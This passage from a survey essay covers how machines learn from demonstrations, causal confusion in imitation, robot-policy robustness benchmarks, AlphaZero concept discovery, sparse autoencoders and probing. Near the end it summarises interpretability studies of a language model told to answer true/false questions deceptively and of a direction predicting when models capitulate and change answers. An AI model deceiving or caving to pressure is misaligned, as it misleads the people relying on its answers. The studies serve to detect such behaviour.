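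Most of the gain came from the change in the betas. Without it, the reward after an explanation changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the new betas in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, using those betas is justified only with information about what people were attending to, which the explanation provides. People did follow the explanation, reporting that they emphasised the named feature in 23 of 24 lessons, compared with 15 of 24 after watching the robot.

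The study leaves two important steps untested. The researchers chose the feature the robot named, and it was always the right one, so the study did not show whether the variance test could identify that feature from real people's demonstrations. Participants had also been told to care about all four features, so the experiment could not show whether the robot's question distinguishes people who don't care about the laptop from people who weren't paying attention to it. Those who don't care might start avoiding the laptop simply because the robot mentioned it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all, which would also be quicker than another three demonstrations.

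### Features proposed by language models

A person who says "keep the cup upright" has named the missing feature. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the language model that turns such remarks into features also checks whether a new feature is needed by comparing the remark with the current list. Like the test for low beta, this check can detect a missing feature, but it doesn't depend on how well the wrong goal fits the person's pushes. If someone complains that the cup is tilting, the model can detect the missing feature even if a preference about height could explain their pushes.

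Hwang and colleagues use language to narrow down what a robot's reward function depends on. Their robot records 19 numbers, and a language model marks the ones that matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". During training, the robot randomly changes the unmarked numbers and penalises its reward function if the reward changes. This matched the performance of a method that only took the instruction as an extra input, with up to 4.7 times less data. The penalty still works when some of the marks are wrong. Deleting the unmarked numbers instead worked poorly when the language model chose them, because the reward function can't use a number that was wrongly deleted.

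People's instructions are often vaguer than this. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what the person was avoiding. In a test with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. With clear instructions, the model marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of those it marked were irrelevant. When it had clarified the instructions itself, it missed about 12% of the relevant numbers. On a real arm, the learned rewards' shortfall from the best movement was 45% smaller than the simpler method's, and 59% smaller when the researchers supplied perfect marks.

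These results come from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, recent work still has people check what the model produces. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes features for simple grid games and the policy that uses them. Each feature is a short piece of code, such as a function that returns 1 if there is a key in the cell directly ahead. The researchers watch the policy play, and if it fails, they describe the failure and ask the model to try again. This catches features that cause visible failures, but it would miss a wrong feature that happens to match the right one in every game they watch.

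A language model can quickly write a function for the tilt of a cup if the robot measures tilt. It helps less with preferences that few people share, or with those that people can't put into words, for which traces and similarity questions remain useful. Merker and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to remove features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, so that the robot doesn't ask people about every object on the table. One of the objects they intended it to remove was a bowl. If the bowl were an heirloom, the robot would never ask its owner about it, and the owner would have to push the arm away. A low beta might then indicate that something was missing, but each other feature a language model has added makes it more likely that some combination of them will explain the push by chance.

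## Imitating a driver by watching the brake light

An extra feature can make a machine worse at a task even when the machine already has the features it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive by imitating a person. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks learn to predict the driver's recorded actions accurately, but the first does so by learning to brake when the light is on, so only the second drives well on the road.

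### Why the light predicts braking

Suppose the car records ten frames a second, and once a minute a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes for two seconds. The light in each frame shows what the driver did in the frame before. A network that follows this rule, braking exactly when the light is on, matches the driver in all but two of the minute's 600 frames, or 99.7% of the time. The exceptions are the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. But when the network drives, the light shows the network's own braking. The light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

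De Haan and colleagues explain the failure with a diagram of what causes what. For the brake light, it comes down to two chains:

pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → driver brakes now

pedestrian a moment ago → driver braked a moment ago → light on now

The driver brakes for a pedestrian, and braking turns on the light, so the light and the braking occur together in the recordings, although the light has no effect on the driver. When the network drives, it takes the driver's place, so the light stays off until the network brakes, however many pedestrians are in the road.

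Switching the light on by hand would reveal the difference, because the driver would carry on as before. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can predict the driver's response to every change of this kind only if it has identified the right causes of the driver's actions.

Recordings alone may not identify which variables caused the expert's actions. The researchers tried a standard statistical test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The learner was given two variables that influenced the expert, plus the expert's previous action, which didn't. The two causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the previous action carried 0.65, more than one of the causes. The test measures how much information each variable adds once the previous situation and action are known.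 All three added less than 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them is a cause. The test fails because the previous situation and action almost completely determine the present situation, so the present situation adds almost no information.

### More information, worse driving

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues used MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had already learned the tasks. Some learners could see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit in the corner of the game screen. Others saw random noise instead of the number, or the game screen without the digit.

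Learners that weren't shown the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were shown it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never caught up. In Pong, the learners shown the previous action were better at predicting expert moves they hadn't trained on, but worse at playing. The usual check, testing a learner on held-out recordings, therefore favoured the learners that played worse.

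The researchers found the same pattern in earlier results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network also received the car's recent path, which shows what the driver has just been doing.

| Network | Error on held-out driving | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
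| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic driving. But the collision counts have wide margins (±5.7 and ±2.6), and nobody checked whether the first network was copying its own past actions.

### One network for every set of causes

Their remedy has two stages. If the learner observes n variables, and each may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A vector G represents one set, with a 1 for every variable in it and a 0 for every other. A single network learns a policy for each set:

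action = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here X ⊙ G is the observation X with the excluded variables set to zero. During training, the software keeps choosing G at random, so the same network learns to drive using the pedestrian alone, the light alone, both or neither.

The next stage is to find the right G. In one version, called policy execution, the machine picks a G, acts on it for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each variable contributes, and the machine then favours sets containing the variables that helped. This makes large problems manageable because the regression estimates only one contribution per variable. In Pong, a separate network had compressed each screen into 30 variables, which form over a billion possible sets. In the other version, the machine looks for situations where the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do. A good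 situation to ask about would be a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off.

On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution identified the true causes and, after tens of episodes, performed nearly as well as learners that had never seen the previous action. GAIL, an established method that trains a learner until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to reach that level on Hopper. Policy execution also closed the performance gap in Pong and UpNDown, and narrowed it in Enduro.

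Asking the expert a few dozen questions closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert didn't help on the Atari games. The researchers suggest that agreement with an expert only imperfectly predicts a good score.

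Policy execution requires a reward, and people often use demonstrations because they can't specify one. A single score at the end of each drive is easier to provide than a full reward function. But on some of those drives, the car would have to run the policy that watches only the brake light, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

### Having a concept and relying on it

The network that brakes for the light may also represent the pedestrian well. If so, its ontology contains everything the driver used, and its mistake is a statistical shortcut, relying on a feature that predicts the driver's actions in the recordings instead of the one that explains them. Strictly speaking, this is not an ontology mismatch, because the network has a concept of the pedestrian but doesn't use it.

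The MountainCar and Hopper experiments are of this kind. The researchers supplied the true causes as separate variables, and the learners recovered once they stopped using the previous action. In another MountainCar test, the researchers mixed the three variables so that each number the learner received combined all three. This lost no information, but switching off any one number now removed part of the true causes too. Rewards fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. The remedy therefore depends on the learner's ontology, because a learner with a single variable for "pedestrian or brake light" cannot keep one and discard the other.

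A shortcut can also prevent a concept from forming. A network that learns everything from demonstrations develops a concept of a pedestrian only if the concept reduces its errors. In the invented example, relying on the brake light leaves only two errors a minute to correct, so the network might never learn to recognise pedestrians, which would be a real ontology mismatch. Similarly, an image classifier that can identify a cat from its fur gains little from learning the cat's shape.

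Both networks would drive past the pedestrian, so we can't tell from this failure alone which kind is driving. One test would be to cover the dashboard and provide a few new demonstrations, since a network that already represents pedestrians should need far fewer than one that doesn't. Reading concepts from inside the network, which the next section discusses, could show that it represents pedestrians, but not that its braking depends on them.

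A learner that cannot observe what the expert saw needs a different remedy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of learning to price airline tickets from past prices. The airline's experts know about holidays and events that are missing from the data. Operating costs, which neither the experts nor the learner can see at the time, also push prices up and down. Past prices can help the learner work out what the experts knew about the season, but they also reflect random changes in cost. To separate the two, their method uses records old enough that their random cost changes are unrelated to today's. History made the Grand Theft Auto driver worse, but this method can benefit from it if someone knows roughly how long the random changes last.

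### The cup that always stands next to a bowl

People often know what they are paying attention to and can tell the robot. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, consider an arm that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The arm could learn to reach for the cup, or for a spot beside the bowl. Suppose the cup is always 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl. Then the rule

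target = w · (position of cup) + (1 − w) · (position of bowl + 10 cm)

fits every demonstration for any value of w. If someone moves the bowl 20 centimetres and leaves the cup alone, a robot with w = 1 still reaches the cup, but a robot with w = 0.5 misses it by 10 centimetres.

Dai and colleagues give a general version of this argument for linear policies. They say that any correlation between the cup and the bowl leaves w undetermined, but the argument works only if the relationship is exact. If the distance between them varies a little, enough demonstrations will favour w = 1, though a small and noisy set might not.

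CIVIL gives the person two ways to indicate what matters. Before the demonstrations, they stick small printed markers on the relevant objects, and a camera tracks the markers' positions. During the demonstrations, they say what they are doing, such as "pick up the cup". A vision model finds the objects they marked or mentioned, and the software blacks out the rest of each image.

The robot learns to imitate the person from these masked images, and part of its representation has to reproduce the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech. The software also paints over the markers in the training images, because the robot might otherwise learn to look for them. If CIVIL were used to teach driving and the driver mentioned only the pedestrian, the masking would in effect hide the dashboard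 from the robot.

In a simulated test, the robot had to pick up a red block. The block had been on the left or right of the table in every demonstration. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL had also been trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position, which may explain part of its advantage.

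The researchers then built misleading coincidences into four tasks for a real robot arm. In one, the arm had to stir vegetables or scoop meat. During the demonstrations, a tomato can was always nearby when the pan held vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it held meat, but this pattern didn't hold in the tests. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL did significantly better than two alternatives on all four tasks. One alternative, which also received images of the relevant objects, succeeded less than 15% of the time. It had to find the objects again while it worked, and often lost track of them when the gripper touched them.

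Finally, ten people, eight of whom had worked with robots before, taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each person gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. Trained on seven minutes of pooled demonstrations, CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and ordinary imitation in about 40%. Much of the difference was in precision. Ordinary imitation failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests and CIVIL in 15%, even though the cup always started in the same place. The markers therefore helped more than two extra demonstrations per person, but perhaps mainly because they gave exact positions.

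The method also relies on people to mention everything that matters, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget something. If a driver forgot to mention traffic lights, the software would black them out.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Large robot policies have the same problem. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. Most learn mainly by imitation. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks, where many succeed more than 90% of the time.

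Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice. They tried bigger changes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the model reached for where it had been. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the model still went for the dressing. Two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time once an object moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units. π0.5, a successor to π0 with more varied training data, did not fail completely until about 0.4.

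*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, applied one at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of these models, in percent.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Objects moved or added | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
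| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

The models performed fairly well with new backgrounds, and several also did well with extra objects on the table. They did much worse when the target object moved. A person would consider the camera's position irrelevant to the task, but moving the camera made UniVLA fail almost every time.

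OpenVLA-OFT's modest drop in performance when the wording changed is weak evidence that it understands language. Fei and colleagues also gave it blank instructions, and it did about as well as before on LIBERO's Object tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to reach for the original object.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something". A modified π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of the Object tasks, but in only 5.4% of the Goal tasks, where the same scene can go with several instructions. The scene alone identifies each Object task, so a model can ignore the words without making errors in training. *LangForce* (2026) finds that ordinary training encourages models to ignore the words even on the Goal tasks, where models become overconfident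 in guessing the instruction from the image.

An overall robustness score can hide the problem. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported an overall score of 87.8% on the *LIBERO-Plus* tests, 2.1 points above π0.5, but its model scored only 58.4% when the layout changed and 60.9% when the camera moved. Most of these tests keep the task the same as in the demonstrations. When given an instruction for a new task in a familiar scene, π0.5 succeeds 0.75% of the time, according to earlier results cited by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*.

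### When more varied data helps

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further demonstrations with varied scenes. Its total score on their tests rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera position changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a new position. The training scenes varied in the same ways as the test scenes, so the result mainly shows that training on a kind of change helps a model cope with it. None of the seven changes gives the robot a new goal, so the scores don't show whether the model had started to follow its instructions.

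To help, variety in the demonstrations has to break the particular coincidence that a model relies on. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with π0 on a real robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They trained the model on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second position. When they asked for the second object while filming from the first position, the robot tended to go for the first object. It succeeded in only 20% of tests of these new combinations. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75%. Using software to generate images of the original demonstrations from the other camera position raised it from 20% to 55%.

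Before the third object was added, the camera position determined which object π0 should pick, so it provided one bit of information. If half the demonstrations from each position show the third object, the camera position only narrows the choice to two objects and provides half a bit. The model then has to use the instruction or the objects to decide between the two.

The new demonstrations contained nothing about the first two objects, so whatever π0 needed to tell them apart must already have been in its earlier training or in the original demonstrations. This is good evidence that the model failed mainly because its training hadn't required it to use information about the objects, not because it lacked that information.

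More variety in the demonstrations can also make a model generalize worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The success rate of a smaller model, MiniVLA, on new combinations of position and task fell to zero, because the camera position now identified the task exactly. The largest public collection of robot demonstrations, Open X-Embodiment, has a similar weakness, because its more than a million episodes come from separate datasets with their own scenes, cameras and tasks. Three models trained on it picked up a Coke can when instructed to put a spoon on a towel. The researchers did not establish which coincidences in the collection were responsible, so it is hard to choose which demonstrations to add.

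Changing the model may help too. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports good results with new wording, lighting, backgrounds and layouts after training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, and credits the strong vision-language model its policy is built on. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead attributes differences in robustness to how information from the vision-language model reaches the part that controls the arm. Its design lost nothing when the wording changed, but fell from 88.6% to 67.3% when the layout changed and to 9.8% when the camera moved. A robot can therefore have a component that interprets the instruction correctly and still fail to carry it out.

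Tang and colleagues used no demonstrations. They started with a general reasoning model that could already read instructions and interpret images, and trained it on LIBERO by trial and error, rewarding it only for completing the task. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of the same tasks.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
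| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
| Objects swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |

π0.5 still did better when the researchers changed only the wording or the look of the objects, since the movement it had learned was still correct.

Learning from reward resembles policy execution because the model finds out what works by acting. But reward alone probably doesn't explain the result, because in scenes that identify the task, a model that ignored its instructions would have earned just as much reward. Tang and colleagues suggest that their model kept the ability to read an instruction and a scene, and that the new training taught it to act on what it read. It also reasons at length before every move, and its success on the original tasks fell to 21.9% when they set it to reason less. The two models differ in their starting point, their training and their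 use of reasoning, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these keeps the reasoning model following its instructions.

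## What chess grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's concepts

In the cases so far, a person gives the demonstrations and a machine interprets them. With AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, the roles are reversed, and human players try to learn from the machine's moves. AlphaZero became stronger than the best human players by playing only against itself. Because it learned without human games, it may distinguish positions in ways that no player has thought of. A player who lacks its concepts can copy a move without learning where else to play one like it.

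### Searching AlphaZero for human concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves. The main part of the network has 20 layers. Each layer turns the position into 16,384 numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer.

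McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in these numbers with probes. A probe is a simple predictor trained on a network's activations. For a concept c, such as the safety of the king, it has the form

c(position) ≈ w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations at one layer. The researchers fitted w and b to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and left AlphaZero itself unchanged. A penalty pushed most of the weights in w to zero, which made it harder for the probe to assemble a complicated concept of its own. They scored the probe on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

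Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with separate functions for things like king safety and piece mobility. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A probe can succeed simply because a concept is easy to read from the board, so they ran the same probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these probes failed everywhere.

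For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer preprint of the study, reports that by step 64,000 a probe at the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead before any search begins.

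Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between early versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that AlphaZero had a crude grasp of piece values at 16,000 training steps and a solid one at 32,000. This fits the timing found by the probes. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the piece counts alone, the weights for the pieces also settled close to the values that beginners learn.

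The probes failed for some concepts, especially those involving pawns. The penalty on weights may be responsible, since a board usually has more pawns than other pieces. Probes could read some concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, much better from the trained network's early layers than from its later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different program that plays at grandmaster level. The accuracy with which it encoded concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% in the deeper ones.

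The decline could mean that a network has used a concept and discarded it, or that it stores the concept in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum. Either way, human concepts poorly describe the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues also broke AlphaZero's activity into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

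### Extracting a concept that has no name

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already specified. To find concepts that nobody has, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They took two versions of the program that differed by 75 Elo rating points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. They picked out positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions disagreed about the best move, since those positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late.

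In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it favours and others that it rejects. The researchers look for a direction in the network, a vector v, along which the favoured line scores higher than a rejected one at every step t:

minimise |v|₁ such that v · h⁺(t) ≥ v · h⁻(t) for every t.

Here h⁺(t) and h⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the favoured and rejected lines, respectively, and |v|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small leaves most entries at zero. The inequality needs some margin in practice, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

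Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only three activations. The favoured line gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), and the rejected line gives (2, 3, 1) and then (3, 4, 2). With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), so the concept is whatever the second activation measures. If AlphaZero chose its line to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also compare the favoured line with rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, which rules out more possible vectors.

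Finding such a vector proves little by itself, because with 16,384 activations and far fewer comparisons, some vector will nearly always fit. That vector may mean nothing outside the position it came from, so most of the work is filtering the candidate vectors.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. The researchers search for other positions in which the concept's vector separates AlphaZero's favoured line from a rejected one, and call these the concept's prototypes. They then take an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, train it on some of them, and test it on the rest. For comparison, they train another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts that the paper illustrates, brief training on prototypes taught the earlier version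 as much as it would have learned from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore have been good training material in general, as well as examples of a particular concept.

The second filter is novelty. The researchers record the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and on positions from grandmasters' games, and extract a set of basic directions from each. They then try to rebuild v from each set:

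novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A concept passes the filter if this value is positive for every number of directions tested. The filter removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates after both stages.

This is weaker evidence of novelty than it appears, for two reasons. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from those games than from human games. The human games also pass through AlphaZero's network, so the score measures how AlphaZero represents the positions that grandmasters reach. A grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely reach positions that call for it.

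### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player received three or four concepts that no other player received, with four puzzles per concept. The players first tried to find AlphaZero's move in each puzzle, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after.

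| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

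Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two. Because scores change only by whole puzzles, results with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which would still be significant. But a test that counts only rises and falls does not find a significant difference, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

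The missing control group is a bigger problem. All four players studied AlphaZero's concepts, and none studied a random selection of its moves instead. The researchers had made this comparison with the student networks. Without it, we can't rule out that the players simply learned to expect counterintuitive answers in this test and reject the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

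In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. To someone without the right concept, this demonstration looks like a wasted move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This is normally a bad trade, and it would lose here if the pawn had not advanced, but White comes out better because the advance has weakened the protection around Black's king.

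Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas to chess players. Schut and colleagues count new combinations of existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge too, and suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly because it has fewer fixed habits about which ideas suit which positions. If that is right, the players already had most of the concepts but had not thought to use them here. If AlphaZero instead groups these positions under one distinction that players do not make, the difference is an ontology mismatch. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, and the researchers concede that it is not obvious what the example positions for a concept have in common.

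The players also had a harder task than the adults who learned "fep" from three pictures with the same name. The grandmasters saw their puzzles without labels, so they had to work out which ones belonged together as well as what they had in common. A follow-up study could label the groups, and could let the players try other moves against AlphaZero, as Schut and colleagues suggest.

The research also has a use beyond chess. The forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects it to the problem of getting a machine to report what it knows, which a later section covers.

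### Listing the features of a language model

Schut and colleagues rely on a search that labels some lines as better than others. Researchers who study language models more often use sparse autoencoders, which need neither a search nor a list of human concepts. These start from the observation that a single activation in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so that reading activations one at a time is not very informative. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites all the activations at one point as a sum of a few features:

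h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active at the moment. The dictionary may contain many thousands of directions, but only a few dozen have a non-zero f at any one time. Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as close to h as possible while keeping most f's at zero. A person or another language model then looks at the passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common.

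The method has produced many features that people can understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes". The description scored 0.94 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. Other researchers had already applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Some hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie.

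Such a check would require the list to be complete, and it would help if only one list were possible. Paulo and Belrose tested the second condition by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. The pairs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features appeared in none of the others.

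Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or allowed more features to be active at once, and more when they were trained longer. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent features than the newer type Paulo and Belrose mainly used. Earlier studies of the older type, with smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2.

Many of the unshared features were meaningless, but some were not. One run on Pythia produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest feature in the other run responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second run might have concluded that the model did not distinguish these citations.

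*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the size of the dictionary causes a related problem. Larger dictionaries contain features that are entirely missing from smaller ones, so the smaller ones are incomplete. But many features in the larger dictionaries are combinations of features from a smaller one, so they are not basic units. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

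The most thorough study of the random starting point is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensated for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The unstable features were also more superficial, with descriptions that mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

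Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features in different runs cover much the same region of the network's activity, but each run divides that region differently. Similarly, two maps can locate every place equally well even if one measures distance north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Counting matching features therefore understates how much the runs' results agree about what the network distinguishes. The researchers built a more stable dictionary by pooling several runs and keeping the features that recurred, and it described the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

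The 75% and 30% figures are consistent, because GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama 3 8B and the dictionary had only 16,384 features. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as models and dictionaries grew, and the leading models of late 2026 are far larger than either of these two. For now, finding a feature in a dictionary is decent evidence that the model makes the distinction, while the feature's absence is weak evidence that the model doesn't.

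### Finding a concept is not the same as finding its use

Even if a probe can tell from a driving network's activations whether there is a pedestrian in the road, the network might still drive straight past one.

The probe may have found something other than pedestrians. If most pedestrians in the recordings are on zebra crossings, a probe that detects crossings will score well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a probe has found the intended concept, because a strongly correlated feature can produce the same accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that may be detecting how common each word is.

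Alternatively, the network may represent pedestrians but rely on the brake light. Researchers can test this by removing the information that the probe reads and checking whether the behaviour changes. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of this kind, removing a property often left a network's predictions unchanged.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a detailed version of this test on Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The researchers gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. An existing probe could read the truth of a statement from the model's activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each.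 Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed 16 features at a time. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists reversed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

Features chosen for their influence on the answer can be expected to influence it, so the more informative result is how little effect the features that most moved the probe's reading had on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Both figures are well above the 1% for random features, so alignment with a probe is some evidence of what a model uses, but it is an unreliable guide.

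*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that some failures come from weak probes. It tested directions that predict when a language model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the first was clearly better than chance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but it is reasonable to conclude that a probe that beats chance may still detect something that does not affect the model's behaviour.

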